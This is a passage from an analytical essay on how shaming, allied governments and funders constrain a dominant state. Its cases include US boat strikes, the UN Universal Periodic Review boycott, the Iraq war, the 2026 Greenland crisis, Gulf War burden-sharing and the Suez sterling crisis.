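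The government may first dispute that it was involved at all. The Defense Department had already denied responsibility before the suit, Rios reported in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*. Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours before the attack and found nothing illegal. Human Rights Watch investigated with medical records, vessel-tracking data and satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last known position, but could not establish who launched the drones (International Business Times UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026)). If the case gets past the immunity stage, the judge could order the government to produce records of where its ships and drones were that day, unless it successfully claimed the records were state secrets.

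## Public criticism: the evidence on naming and shaming

The families suing over the boat strikes first have to persuade a judge that they may sue at all. Human rights groups, newspapers, UN officials and foreign governments can condemn the United States for the strikes without establishing jurisdiction or getting past its immunity. This is naming and shaming, or publicly criticising a government for violating a norm in order to change its conduct. The critics hope to damage the country's reputation, and Grant and Keohane consider such damage one of the few penalties that anyone can consistently impose on a very powerful democracy.

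### From exposure to reform

Shaming works only if several steps succeed. Somebody has to discover and publicise an abuse. People whose opinion matters to the government have to hear about it and think worse of the government. Its leaders then have to decide that the abuse is no longer worth the loss of standing abroad or support at home, and the people who carry it out have to stop. Kinzelbach and Lehmann (2015) compare shaming to a megaphone, which needs an audience and can build pressure from "above" (abroad) and from "below" (within the country).

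Any of these stages can fail. Exposure is difficult in the boat strikes because the US government has generally not named the dead and keeps its legal reasoning secret. Audiences abroad may prefer to keep quiet. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told UChicago News in 2023 that many Muslim-majority countries would not condemn China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, because they feared losing a profitable partner. The United States was similarly reluctant to shame Saudi Arabia over the journalist Jamal Khashoggi's death in 2018.

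Public criticism may fail because audiences at home rally behind their government, or because leaders offer a minor concession and carry on with the abuse. Even a leader who wants to end torture may fail, because many police officers and prison guards work with little supervision. This last problem does not apply to the boat strikes, because the armed forces carry them out on orders and could be ordered to stop.

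### What governments did after criticism

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical test of naming and shaming, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted three sources of criticism: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. Each country's score for a year, from 0 to 3, was the number of these sources that had criticised it.

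She then looked at what its government did the following year. One scale, from 0 to 8, measured political terror, which includes killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Another, from 0 to 6, measured violations of political rights, such as abuses of the electoral process. She allowed for wealth, population, war, democracy and the country's earlier record.

Governments often improved political rights after criticism, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced terror. The differences were small. By her main estimate, a country criticised by all three sources would score about 0.17 points higher for terror the next year than one criticised by none, and that gap could easily be chance. The statistical evidence for increases in torture and disappearances was stronger. Democracies responded no better than other governments.

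Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders can change an election law more easily than they can control their police. Others use terror to cancel out the reforms they made to satisfy foreigners. Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, closely followed foreign press coverage of himself. During the 2008 election his men attacked the opposition leader, Morgan Tsvangirai, and his supporters until Tsvangirai withdrew.

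Amanda Murdie and David Davis reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012. They used Reuters reports to identify more than 400 actions that human rights groups had directed at governments between 1992 and 2004, and compared them with the records of about 130 countries. In their summary for OpenGlobalRights, they say that criticism by international groups did not improve matters on its own, but reduced abuses such as torture and killing when there were many rights groups inside the country, or when foreign governments, international organisations or individuals abroad joined in. Pressure from abroad mattered more than domestic groups and could work without them.

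This is hard to reconcile with Hafner-Burton's finding that even criticism from all three of her sources did not reduce terror. The two studies cover different years and count different kinds of criticism, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If Murdie and Davis are right, critics of the boat strikes have one of the two kinds of help, because American groups such as the ACLU are numerous and active. That might be enough. The stronger kind will be harder to get, because foreign governments have more reason to be careful with the United States than with almost any other country.

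### The worst abusers attract the most criticism

Studies of shaming have a selection problem because critics concentrate on governments that are already abusive and would probably go on being abusive anyway. A link between criticism and later abuse therefore doesn't show that criticism causes abuse, just as the poor health of hospital patients doesn't show that hospitals make people ill. Researchers can allow for the differences they measure, such as wealth or war, but a government planning a crackdown may attract critics before the crackdown appears in any data.

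Critics also choose their targets for other reasons. Amnesty wrote more about powerful countries, according to earlier research that Hafner-Burton cites. The targets of its ten most intense campaigns in 2000 included the United States and Britain, which had low scores for repression, but only three of the eleven countries with the worst scores for terror. A researcher who ignored this could easily mistake Amnesty's priorities for an effect of its criticism.

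Hafner-Burton tried to avoid the problem by using factors that affect how much criticism a country receives without directly affecting how much it abuses people. For terror, she used the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN votes it missed. The estimate was too imprecise to distinguish an increase in terror from no change, and she advised particular caution. A large army may also make repression easier, which would invalidate this method.

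A lottery made a better test possible. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, drew lots to help decide the order of its Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which every UN member has to answer questions from other governments about its human rights record every four or five years. Each session lasts three and a half hours, and in the first two rounds a country received about 150 recommendations on average. Because the order was largely random, *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) compares years with a review to years without one, from 2008 to 2020.

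The table shows how often governments took three steps in those years.

| Step | Years without a review | Years with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty for political opponents | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| Starting to prosecute officials for abuses, after a year with no prosecutions | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| New truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Schmidt found no change in torture, political killings or overall respect for human rights, and no sign that review made any of them worse. Schmidt argues that governments do things that will look good at the session and avoid truth commissions because these might expose more abuses. A freed prisoner benefits whatever the government's motive, but someone whose relative disappeared years ago may lose the best chance of learning what happened.

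Trials and truth commissions are rare, and only one government set up a truth commission in a review year. The results for both also become less certain under a stricter test, which accounts for 56 states getting their review year through Council membership rather than by lot.

Schmidt's clearest example is weaker than it looks. In October 2013 Israel's delegation opened its review by announcing that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Israel called the release a confidence-building measure with the Palestinians, and the United States had helped to broker an earlier one. Israel's talks with the Palestinians probably explain the release, though the review may have influenced when Israel announced it.

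The lottery also cannot measure the effect of knowing that a review will come eventually, because every country knows that. Criticism may work mostly by deterring governments that expect it. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* and *Get the word out* (2024), in the *Journal of Peace Research*, both make this argument. A government that has started killing people probably expected condemnation and decided to put up with it, so more condemnation will hardly change its mind. Critics get no credit for the governments they deterred, because those governments never started killing.

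The essay's evidence covers human rights monitoring around the world between 1976 and 2017. Torture was about 60% less common where monitoring was very high than where it was very low, and in many countries monitoring reduced the chance of new abuses by 30%. Shaming itself had no effect. But less repressive governments are also more likely to let monitors work, which may explain some of the relationship.

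The essay's example is the Zapatista uprising in southern Mexico in 1994. The army had surrounded the rebels, and the government negotiated because people around the world were watching. But the uprising began on the day Mexico's free trade agreement with the United States and Canada took effect, so the government also had to worry about investors.

Deterrence failed to prevent the boat strikes. Nobody can count the other operations that American officials considered and dropped because they expected an outcry.

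Rulings on individual cases may have more effect than general criticism. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, studied complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights. After the panel found a violation, repressive governments committed fewer of the worst physical abuses for a short time. The improvement came from cases where a civil society group had represented the victim and could publicise the result. The panel can hear complaints only against countries that have ratified a separate protocol. The United States has never ratified it, so the families of Joseph and Samaroo cannot bring a complaint to the panel.

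### Who does the criticising

Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that the effect of criticism depends heavily on who makes it. A government can dismiss a rival's accusations as propaganda, but it has something to lose by ignoring a country it relies on for trade or security. Allies also have something to lose by speaking out, so they tend to keep quiet, while rivals can condemn freely and often do so in inflammatory terms. Terman told her university's news service that shaming is "most common in situations where it is least likely to be helpful".

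Terman and Voeten (2018) found that in the UPR, governments criticised their allies less often, but the country under review was more likely to accept an ally's recommendation than a nearly identical one from a state with weaker ties to it. Accepting a recommendation is only a promise, though, and a government may make promises to its friends out of politeness. Terman and Byun, in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), found that states criticise adversaries on matters that threaten a government's hold on power and raise safer topics with friends. An ally may therefore be more persuasive on the death penalty, for example, yet never mention the killing of political opponents.

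Jack Snyder of Columbia University thinks the problem is more serious. In *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019), he defines shaming narrowly, as emotionally charged public criticism that attacks who people are as well as what they have done. When outsiders do this, people who identify with the criticized group hear contempt for all of them. They may become angry, defend the practice as part of their culture and support leaders who stand up to foreigners. If religious or political movements then organize around that resistance, reformers may end up further from their goal than before.

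On his account, shaming is least likely to backfire when:

- it concerns a particular action that people can change
- it comes from members of the same group
- it does not condemn widely held attitudes
- it puts pressure on the offender's helpers as well as the offender.

By these criteria, the boat strikes are a better target for public criticism than many abuses. They are a recent government policy that the president could end tomorrow, and many of the people condemning them are American.

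Schmidt's finding of no backlash does not refute Snyder, because diplomats at a UN review mostly make recommendations, which Snyder would not call shaming. Schmidt also mentions survey experiments by Guess and Coppock (2020) whose results do not fit the backlash theory. Backlash certainly happens in some places. In the 2023 interview, Terman noted reports that abuses against gay and transgender people in Uganda and Nigeria had increased after Western countries condemned anti-gay legislation there in 2014, but it is much less certain that backlash usually happens.

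### When the target is a great power

Very little of this evidence is about dominant states. Hafner-Burton's data include the United States, China and Russia, but they are only three of 145 countries, so her averages would have looked much the same even if all three had ignored every criticism. Her results were also similar when she allowed separately for the countries receiving the most publicity, including these three. Her findings therefore do not depend on great powers, and are weak evidence about how they respond to criticism. She does list China and Russia among the countries where severe abuses continued despite years of publicity. The United States does not closely resemble the governments Schoner studied, which were all repressive, or the countries with weak courts where, on Schmidt's evidence, reviews had the clearest effect on amnesties and truth commissions.

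There may never be enough dominant states for this kind of statistical test, but researchers can ask thousands of people in a powerful country how they react to criticism. In a survey experiment, Geoffrey Wallace (2013) found that Americans were less likely to support torture when they learned of legal commitments against it. In a survey by Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022), criticism from foreign countries made Americans more favourable to keeping the Paris climate agreement. Democrats responded more than Republicans, and a government that had partly complied could weaken the effect by replying to the criticism.

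Tingley and Tomz did not find that criticism by allies worked significantly better than criticism by other countries, which doesn't fit well with Terman's theory. Her theory could still be right about leaders, who have to keep dealing with an angry ally, even if voters don't much care which country is complaining. The experiments measured what people said in a survey shortly after reading a few paragraphs. Outside a survey, most Americans would first have to hear about the criticism, which competes with other news and with the government's own account. Even if it changes their opinions, it may not change any votes.

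Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found in 2019 that American criticism could leave Chinese citizens less concerned about human rights in their own country. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate 2025) cites his article as evidence that shaming by governments is often counterproductive. The Chinese government responded to American criticism over the Uyghurs by saying that the United States had "mountains of human rights problems in its own country" and mentioning racial inequality and the 2020 murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. Terman would expect these reactions, because Chinese citizens and officials were responding to a rival. They do not show how either group would respond to a country it trusted.

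Bassan-Nygate also asked why governments keep shaming others if it so often fails, and found that their own voters reward them for it. In March 2022, 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary foreign country that was violating human rights. Half read that the US government had condemned it at the UN and half that it had not, and in both versions the abuses continued.

The condemnation raised approval of the US government's handling of the situation from 3 to 5.3 on a 7-point scale, and belief that the government respected human rights from 3.7 to 5.4. Opposition to torture within the United States fell slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6, so criticising abuses abroad may make voters a little more tolerant of abuses by their own government. In a second experiment with 3,000 people, approval and belief that the government respected rights rose again, but by less. The evidence that opposition to torture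 fell was weak, and there it was statistically significant only after adjustments for the respondents' characteristics and the target's relationship with the United States.

Bassan-Nygate's *Champions and Pariahs* reports a separate experiment in which Americans judged one foreign country's criticism of another. The criticism made them think worse of the target and better of the critic, and slightly strengthened their support for the norm. This supports the idea that shaming damages a country's standing with third parties, though people's relationship with the countries involved affected how strongly they reacted. But all these experiments used American audiences. To find out whether the boat strikes have harmed the United States much, a researcher would have to ask people in countries whose cooperation it needs, and then find out whether their governments acted differently as a result.

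American history offers cases of public criticism, though a single case cannot show how often it works. In the spring of 2018 the first Trump administration separated thousands of children from parents who had crossed the Mexican border illegally. Snyder says that the "firestorm of shaming" that followed had "unimpressive results". That seems too harsh. On 20 June, about six weeks after his attorney general announced the policy behind the separations, Trump signed an order to stop the routine ones. Six days later a federal judge ordered officials to reunite the families. Officials went on separating some families on other grounds, and many children did not see their parents again for years.

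The victims were foreigners, and criticism seems to have helped them. Much of it came from Americans, including members of the president's own party, and reporters could find the children because the government was holding them inside the United States. The families in Trinidad have less of both advantages. Few people saw the men who died in the boats as individuals, and Trinidad's government welcomed the first strike.

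### The American refusal to attend

The UPR ought to be the easiest way to criticise a powerful country. Reviews follow a timetable, so no ally has to take the political risk of starting a campaign. Human Rights Watch's *US Skips UN Periodic Rights Review* (2025) points out that governments created the process to cover every country, whatever its power or size.

The United States took part in its first three reviews. The third was in November 2020, after Trump had withdrawn the country from the Human Rights Council. In August 2025 his second administration announced that it would not take part in the fourth. Nobody represented the United States on 7 November 2025, when other governments were due to question it, or at the rescheduled session on 10 November 2026.

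Other countries have stayed away from parts of the process. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but attended a new one that October. Nicaragua attended its review in 2024 and then refused to complete the final stage. Lane and Storey (2026), in *Achieving Universality*, conclude that the United States is the first country to withdraw from a whole round, without submitting a report on itself. They warn that if withdrawal has no consequences, other dissatisfied governments may follow.

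The United States has so far faced only minor consequences for its boycott. The Council cannot review a country without its participation, so in November 2026 it postponed the session again, to January 2027. The State Department said "we give no credibility to the agency", according to Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026). The European Union regretted the decision and said that all states were subject to scrutiny.

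The Trump administration's absence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a powerful state must always worry about its reputation. The administration may have stayed away because public questioning would have been embarrassing, but it evidently expected an empty seat to be less embarrassing, and the mild response suggests it was right. Its predecessors, with much the same military and economic power, had chosen to attend.

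Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) proposes that the Council ask the UN's human rights chief to report on the United States in March 2027, with victims taking part. The United States could not stop the report by staying away. But the Council's members would have to request it, and the Council has responded to both US absences by setting a new date.

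## Judgement by allies and other governments

The governments that postponed the American human rights review could have penalized the United States for missing it twice, for example by voting against American candidates for UN posts, but they only set new dates. Israel faced more pressure after it missed its review in 2013. Germany's foreign minister warned Benjamin Netanyahu that staying away again would do Israel serious diplomatic damage. Israel also wanted to join the group of Western states at the Council, and the group admitted it soon after it attended its review in October. The Trump administration, by contrast, was not seeking anything that the Council's members could refuse.

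### What governments can withhold from each other

Peer accountability means that other governments evaluate a state's conduct and withhold approval or cooperation if it falls short. Much of this is routine. Keohane's example is financial policy, where governments criticise one another's policies through bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Networks of national regulators also develop standards of good practice, and a country that ignores them is often worse off.

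Peer accountability overlaps with public reputation, but governments can also act on their disapproval by closing an airfield, withholding intelligence or voting against a resolution. It differs from a negotiation constraint in why a government refuses to cooperate. Better terms will win over a government that is bargaining, but not one that objects to what the other state has done.

Britain seems to have passed judgement on American strikes against suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about the boats because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, disputed the report. If the report was right, Britain gave up some goodwill in Washington and asked for nothing in return. The strikes continued, so American forces could evidently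 find boats without British help.

### Refusing to approve the Iraq war

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council voted 15–0 for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq let weapons inspectors return. Governments then disagreed about whether the resolution already allowed war. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its chance. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said France would vote against it whatever the circumstances.

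France never had to use its veto, because the sponsors could not find the nine votes they needed. Even Mexico and Chile held out, although Mexico sold most of its exports to the United States and Chile was waiting for a trade agreement. The sponsors gave up on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later.

France, Germany and Russia withheld approval for the invasion of Iraq and sent no troops. But France and Germany could have withheld more. Germany let American forces use their bases on its territory and sent its own soldiers to guard them, while France let American and British military aircraft cross its airspace. Closing the bases in Germany would have hindered the invasion far more than any UN vote, but it would also have endangered the alliance Germany relied on for its defence.

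Turkey caused the biggest military problem. The United States wanted to send 62,000 troops through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions, which was three votes short of the majority it needed. Ships carrying an American division's equipment had to sail on to Kuwait, and the division missed the opening weeks of the war, though Baghdad still fell on 9 April. Turkey's refusal was partly bargaining, since its government had haggled over the aid, and partly judgement, since most Turks opposed the war.

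Grant and Keohane judged the United States "largely immune" in 2003, citing its military strength, its support at home and the lack of a firm consensus about legitimate conduct. In principle there was a consensus, since the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. But in 1999 NATO, with France and Germany taking part, had bombed Serbia without that approval. An independent commission later called the Kosovo war technically illegal but legitimate, because it protected civilians. After Kosovo, France and Germany could not easily argue that Council approval was indispensable. European governments also disagreed, with Britain, Spain, Italy and Poland supporting Washington.

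### Did refusal make the war more expensive?

The American political scientist Robert Pape thought opponents of the Iraq war had achieved more than this suggests. His *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) described how governments can frustrate a stronger state with diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy instead of armies. He accepted that soft balancing could not stop the invasion, but argued that it could make American military action more expensive and leave Washington with fewer partners.

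The two wars against Iraq offer some support for the idea that other governments contribute more money to a war when the Security Council has authorised it. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which had the Council's authorisation, while American taxpayers paid for most of the war that began in 2003 without it. However, the biggest contributors in 1991 were Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, when Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia. They would have had less reason to pay in 2003 even if the Council had approved the invasion.

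Better evidence comes from India, which in July 2003 turned down an American request for about 17,000 troops for Iraq, saying it would need an explicit UN mandate. The UN Security Council unanimously authorised a multinational force that October, but France, Germany and Russia said they would still not send troops or more money. American soldiers continued to do most of the coalition's fighting and suffer most of its deaths.

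In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth questioned whether these governments were trying to restrain American power at all. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was behind in the polls before the September 2002 election, and opposing the war helped him win. Turkey worried about its economy and about Kurdish separatism. If such local motives explain their opposition, there is little reason to expect the same governments to resist the next American war.

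For people harmed by a dominant state, the purity of its critics' motives matters less than the reliability of the penalty, and a penalty that depends on the date of a German election is unreliable. The penalty also faded quickly. On 22 May 2003 the UN Security Council voted 14–0 to lift sanctions on Iraq, recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers, and give them control over how Iraq's oil revenue was spent. Meanwhile Condoleezza Rice, then the American national security adviser, reportedly advised punishing France, ignoring Germany and forgiving Russia.

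Pape was probably right that the refusal added to the burden of the occupation, though nobody can say by how much. But most of that burden came after the invasion, when the United States needed help it had expected to do without, and by then it was too late to protect Iraqis from the war.

### Greenland, January 2026

Greenland, which has about 57,000 people, is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. Donald Trump had wanted to buy it since his first term. After American forces seized Venezuela's president on 3 January 2026, the White House deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, said the United States had a right to take Greenland. Trump told the *New York Times* on 7 January that only his own morality could stop him, and that there might be "a choice" between having Greenland and preserving NATO. He backed down two weeks later.

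| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 14–15 January | Denmark started sending reinforcements to Greenland. Troops from several allies, including France, joined them. |
| 17 January | Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff from 1 February, rising to 25% in June unless Denmark agreed to sell. About 20,000 people protested in Copenhagen and 4,000 in Nuuk, Greenland's capital. |
| 18 January | The eight governments jointly warned of a "dangerous downward spiral". EU ambassadors held an emergency meeting. |
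| 19 January | Trump again refused to rule out force. More Danish soldiers landed with the head of the army. American stock markets did not open because of a public holiday. |
| 20 January | Trump said there was "no going back". Investors sold heavily when American markets reopened. |
| 21 January | The European Parliament suspended approval of a trade agreement with the United States. Trump ruled out force in a speech at Davos, then dropped the tariffs after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. |
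| 22 January | The EU said that it would resume approval of the trade agreement. |

Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was still insisting on "right, title and ownership" of Greenland shortly before he scrapped the tariffs he had threatened. He said he and Rutte had agreed on the "framework of a future deal". Rutte said they had not discussed who would control the island.

Many European officials credited themselves and concluded that retaliation works better than conciliation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (2026). They had an interest in thinking so, but they had prepared a serious response. The EU had a list of tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, suspended the previous summer. Some leaders, including France's Emmanuel Macron, also wanted to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU restrict American companies'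 access to public contracts and investment.

Investors put pressure on Trump too. *Trump finds a 'solution' to Greenland crisis* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his tariff threat had set off a mass sell-off the day before he withdrew it. He had also paused tariffs in April 2025 after the bond market fell. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026) described economic, political and market pressure as a recurring cause of his reversals.

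At home, the threats were unpopular with both parties. A YouGov poll found that 8% of Americans supported invading Greenland and 73% opposed it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, called the threats "completely inappropriate", and members of Congress from both parties flew to Copenhagen to show support. Reuters' *Trump reversal on Greenland followed push by aides against military option* (2026), citing two people who knew about the discussions, described top officials trying to satisfy the president while calming the allies.

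Trump's threats of force and tariffs may have failed for different reasons. He ruled out force before he met Rutte, while the tariff threat still stood. His aides' resistance, the lack of public support for an invasion and the risk of killing allied soldiers probably explain that decision best. Danish troops had orders to fight back, and the Danish broadcaster DR later reported that they had brought explosives to disable runways.

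The tariffs lasted a few hours longer, and the sell-off fits their withdrawal better than the other explanations do. But the market reaction depended partly on Europe's, because investors feared a trade war and would have had much less to fear if Denmark and its allies had been ready to hand over the island. European resistance was probably necessary, but no one can show that it would have been enough without the fall in share prices.

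Rutte also gave Trump a way to retreat. A 1951 agreement with Denmark already allowed American forces to operate in Greenland, so the allies gave up little by agreeing to a "framework" for Arctic security, and Trump could claim a success.

The crisis had several features of peer accountability. The standard was unusually clear, because the United States had recognised Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland in 1916 and again in 1951. Trump's threat was public, and European governments could impose a penalty. But the penalty ended as soon as the threat did, and the EU went back to its trade agreement. A judge would still have wanted some consequence for threatening an ally, whereas Europe behaved more like a negotiator that had got what it wanted. In July Trump again said that the United States should control Greenland.

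### What Greenlanders could do

Greenlanders have no vote in American elections, and they elect two of the 179 members of parliament in Denmark, which is responsible for their defence and foreign policy. In January they could publicly refuse to be sold, and 4,000 people, about a fifth of Nuuk's population, protested there. But they could not have stopped an invasion or threatened tariffs of their own.

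Greenlanders had more influence over the settlement. The leaders of the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a defence agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. Greenland's parliament approved it on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Sweden Herald's *Greenland's Parliament Approves US Defence Agreement, Denmark to Vote on November 19* (2026). The Danish parliament approved it 109–0 on 19 November. The agreement could not take effect without both parliaments, so Greenlanders had a veto, which the families in Trinidad lack.

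The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik and open new areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, but must give contracts to Greenlandic firms as far as possible.

The clause on any further bases is less reassuring. Under it, the United States "may establish" them, and the parties will settle "implementation details" by mutual agreement. If they cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. Greenland could argue that the clause lets it block a base, while an American negotiator could argue that it only lets Greenland discuss how to build one.

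The security agreement between Denmark, Greenland and the US will still apply if Greenland becomes independent, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). That may be why the pro-independence party Naleraq abstained. Naleraq had previously been the most pro-American party, but it said the deal was bad for Greenlanders, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Duński parlament zdecydował w sprawie Grenlandii. Chodzi o umowę z USA*.

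Trump got part of what he wanted. He told the UN that the United States would build "two enormous military bases", according to The Brussels Times' *Denmark, Greenland and US sign security agreement* (2026). His threats to take the island by force may have gained him little, because Greenland's leaders had already said they were open to closer military ties. But Denmark and Greenland knew of the threats when they negotiated, and this very likely affected the terms.

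### When peers can restrain a dominant state

Other governments are most likely to restrain a dominant state when they agree on the standard, act together and control something it needs. The last condition seems to matter most. Britain based its view of the boat strikes on a well-established rule against unlawful killing, but the United States did not need British intelligence to continue the strikes. In 2003 it wanted the Security Council's approval and the use of Turkey's territory, but could invade Iraq without either. In January 2026 it could not impose tariffs on Europe without hurting American companies and investors.

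Governments unite more easily when an institution already requires them to. The EU has a common trade policy, so the United States could not put tariffs on France and Germany while keeping a separate trade deal with Italy. But each European government decided for itself whether to support the Iraq war, and Washington could reward those that did.

A shared standard helps governments act together, especially if they all benefit from it. Every government wants others to respect its borders, so Denmark's allies were defending a rule that also protects them. They had much less at stake in the deaths of fishermen at sea. Joseph and Samaroo's relatives could not count on their own government to object.

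## Funders, lenders and investors

Trump dropped his tariff threat over Greenland a day after American share prices fell heavily. Investors sold because they expected to lose money, not because they had taken a position on Danish sovereignty. Those who pay for a government's actions can restrain it more deliberately, by refusing to keep funding them.

Grant and Keohane use "market accountability" for pressure from investors and consumers, and "fiscal accountability" for pressure from funders. A funder can say exactly what it wants changed, whereas investors who sell at the same time may each have a different reason.

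Their example of fiscal accountability is the rise of Parliament in seventeenth-century England. Charles I governed without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to summon it to raise money for a war against the Scots, and its members used his need to win concessions. They think large and powerful states are not in Charles's position, because such states don't depend on other people's contributions or on markets. The 1991 Gulf War is a good test of the claim about contributions, since foreign governments paid for most of an American war.

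### The allies' bill for the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That month and the next, American officials asked other governments to help pay for the forces they were sending to the Gulf, and six countries pledged $9.7 billion. A second appeal in early 1991 brought promises of another $44.8 billion, according to *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office. When the fighting stopped at the end of February 1991, the allies still owed most of it. The middle column below comes from White House budget figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Paying the Costs*.

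| Country | Still owed as the fighting ended ($bn) | Paid by April 1992 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Kuwait | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Japan | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Germany | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All contributors | 38.6 | 53.7 |

The share of the war's cost that this covered depends on which costs are counted. The Los Angeles Times article *Putting a Price Tag on War Proves to Be a Battle* reported estimates of $40 billion from the Congressional Budget Office, at least $60 billion from the Pentagon and about $100 billion from the GAO. On the lowest estimate, the allies paid a third more than the war cost, and on the highest they paid a little over half of it.

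In March 1991, the US Senate put pressure on countries that had promised to help pay for the Gulf War, although they still held $38.6 billion of the money. If paying for a war gives countries power over it, theirs should have been greatest then. On 19 March, the Senate voted 98 to 1 to ban arms sales to any country that had not paid what it promised (Los Angeles Times 1991). The Senate committee behind the ban reasoned that a government with money for American weapons could use it to pay its pledge first.

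The final law was milder. It barred arms sales to a country that "has not fulfilled its commitment", which the State Department took to mean one that had missed a payment date. In a July 1991 opinion, the GAO saw no legal objection to that reading (GAO's *B-244177* (1991)). When President George H. W. Bush signed the law, he said he would apply it to countries that had not kept specific commitments "in a reasonable time and manner" (Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Even so, the United States was threatening to punish its funders, and could do so because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Emirates needed its weapons.

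The governments that paid also did not control the spending. Their cash went into a US Treasury account, and only Congress could release it. Congress asked for an annual audit, but the auditors reported to Congress and not to the Saudi or Japanese governments. They confirmed that the money had moved to the right military accounts. They could not confirm that the armed forces had then spent it on the war, because the Defense Department's systems could not reliably separate the war's extra costs from ordinary ones. Saudi Arabia's first pledge did not specify an amount, so the Defense Department calculated one later by adding up what the Saudis had supplied and what they owed.

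Japan and South Korea insisted on deciding who received their money, but neither government seems to have asked for a say in how anyone fought. American officials believed that Japan had promised $9 billion to the United States alone. The Japanese government said the money was for the whole coalition, and it gave $700 million of it to other countries. South Korea similarly sent $30 million to Britain.

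Allies may have paid despite getting so little control because they depended on the alliance. Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994), in *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, found that Japan's contribution fits this explanation, though they caution that Japan is an easy case for it. A government that pays because it needs American protection is in a poor position to withhold the money. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* adds that the United States sometimes prefers its allies to do less for their own defence, because allies that can defend themselves depend on it less. Japan's money also earned it little gratitude. Kuwait left Japan out of the newspaper advertisements it placed in Washington to thank the countries that had freed it.

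The United States could also have managed without the allies' $53.7 billion. The sum was less than 1% of American output in 1991, and Washington could have borrowed it. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without most of these governments' money.

The coalition may have limited the war in another way. Bush later wrote, in a passage quoted by the Associated Press reporter Gedda, that "the coalition would have instantly collapsed" if American forces had gone on to Baghdad to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He was defending a decision that many people had criticised, so he had reason to stress the obstacles. But if he was right, the governments that restrained him were those whose soldiers and approval he needed, and some of them were receiving money. The United States forgave Egypt about $7 billion of military debt during the crisis. Egypt had more bargaining power than Japan because an Arab army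 in the coalition was harder to replace than money.

### The run on sterling in 1956

The 1956 Suez crisis showed that Britain, still something of a great power, depended on a funder. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October by arrangement with Britain and France, which began their own attack two days later. The United States opposed the operation, and on 2 November the UN General Assembly approved an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces.

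Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, describes what happened to the pound. He was the official historian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Britain had fixed the pound at $2.80, so whenever investors sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with dollars from its reserves. Investors were selling even though Britain was earning more abroad than it spent, because they suspected that the government would have to give up the fixed rate. They sold much faster after the invasion of Egypt. The Bank believed that if its reserves fell below $2 billion, everyone would expect a devaluation.

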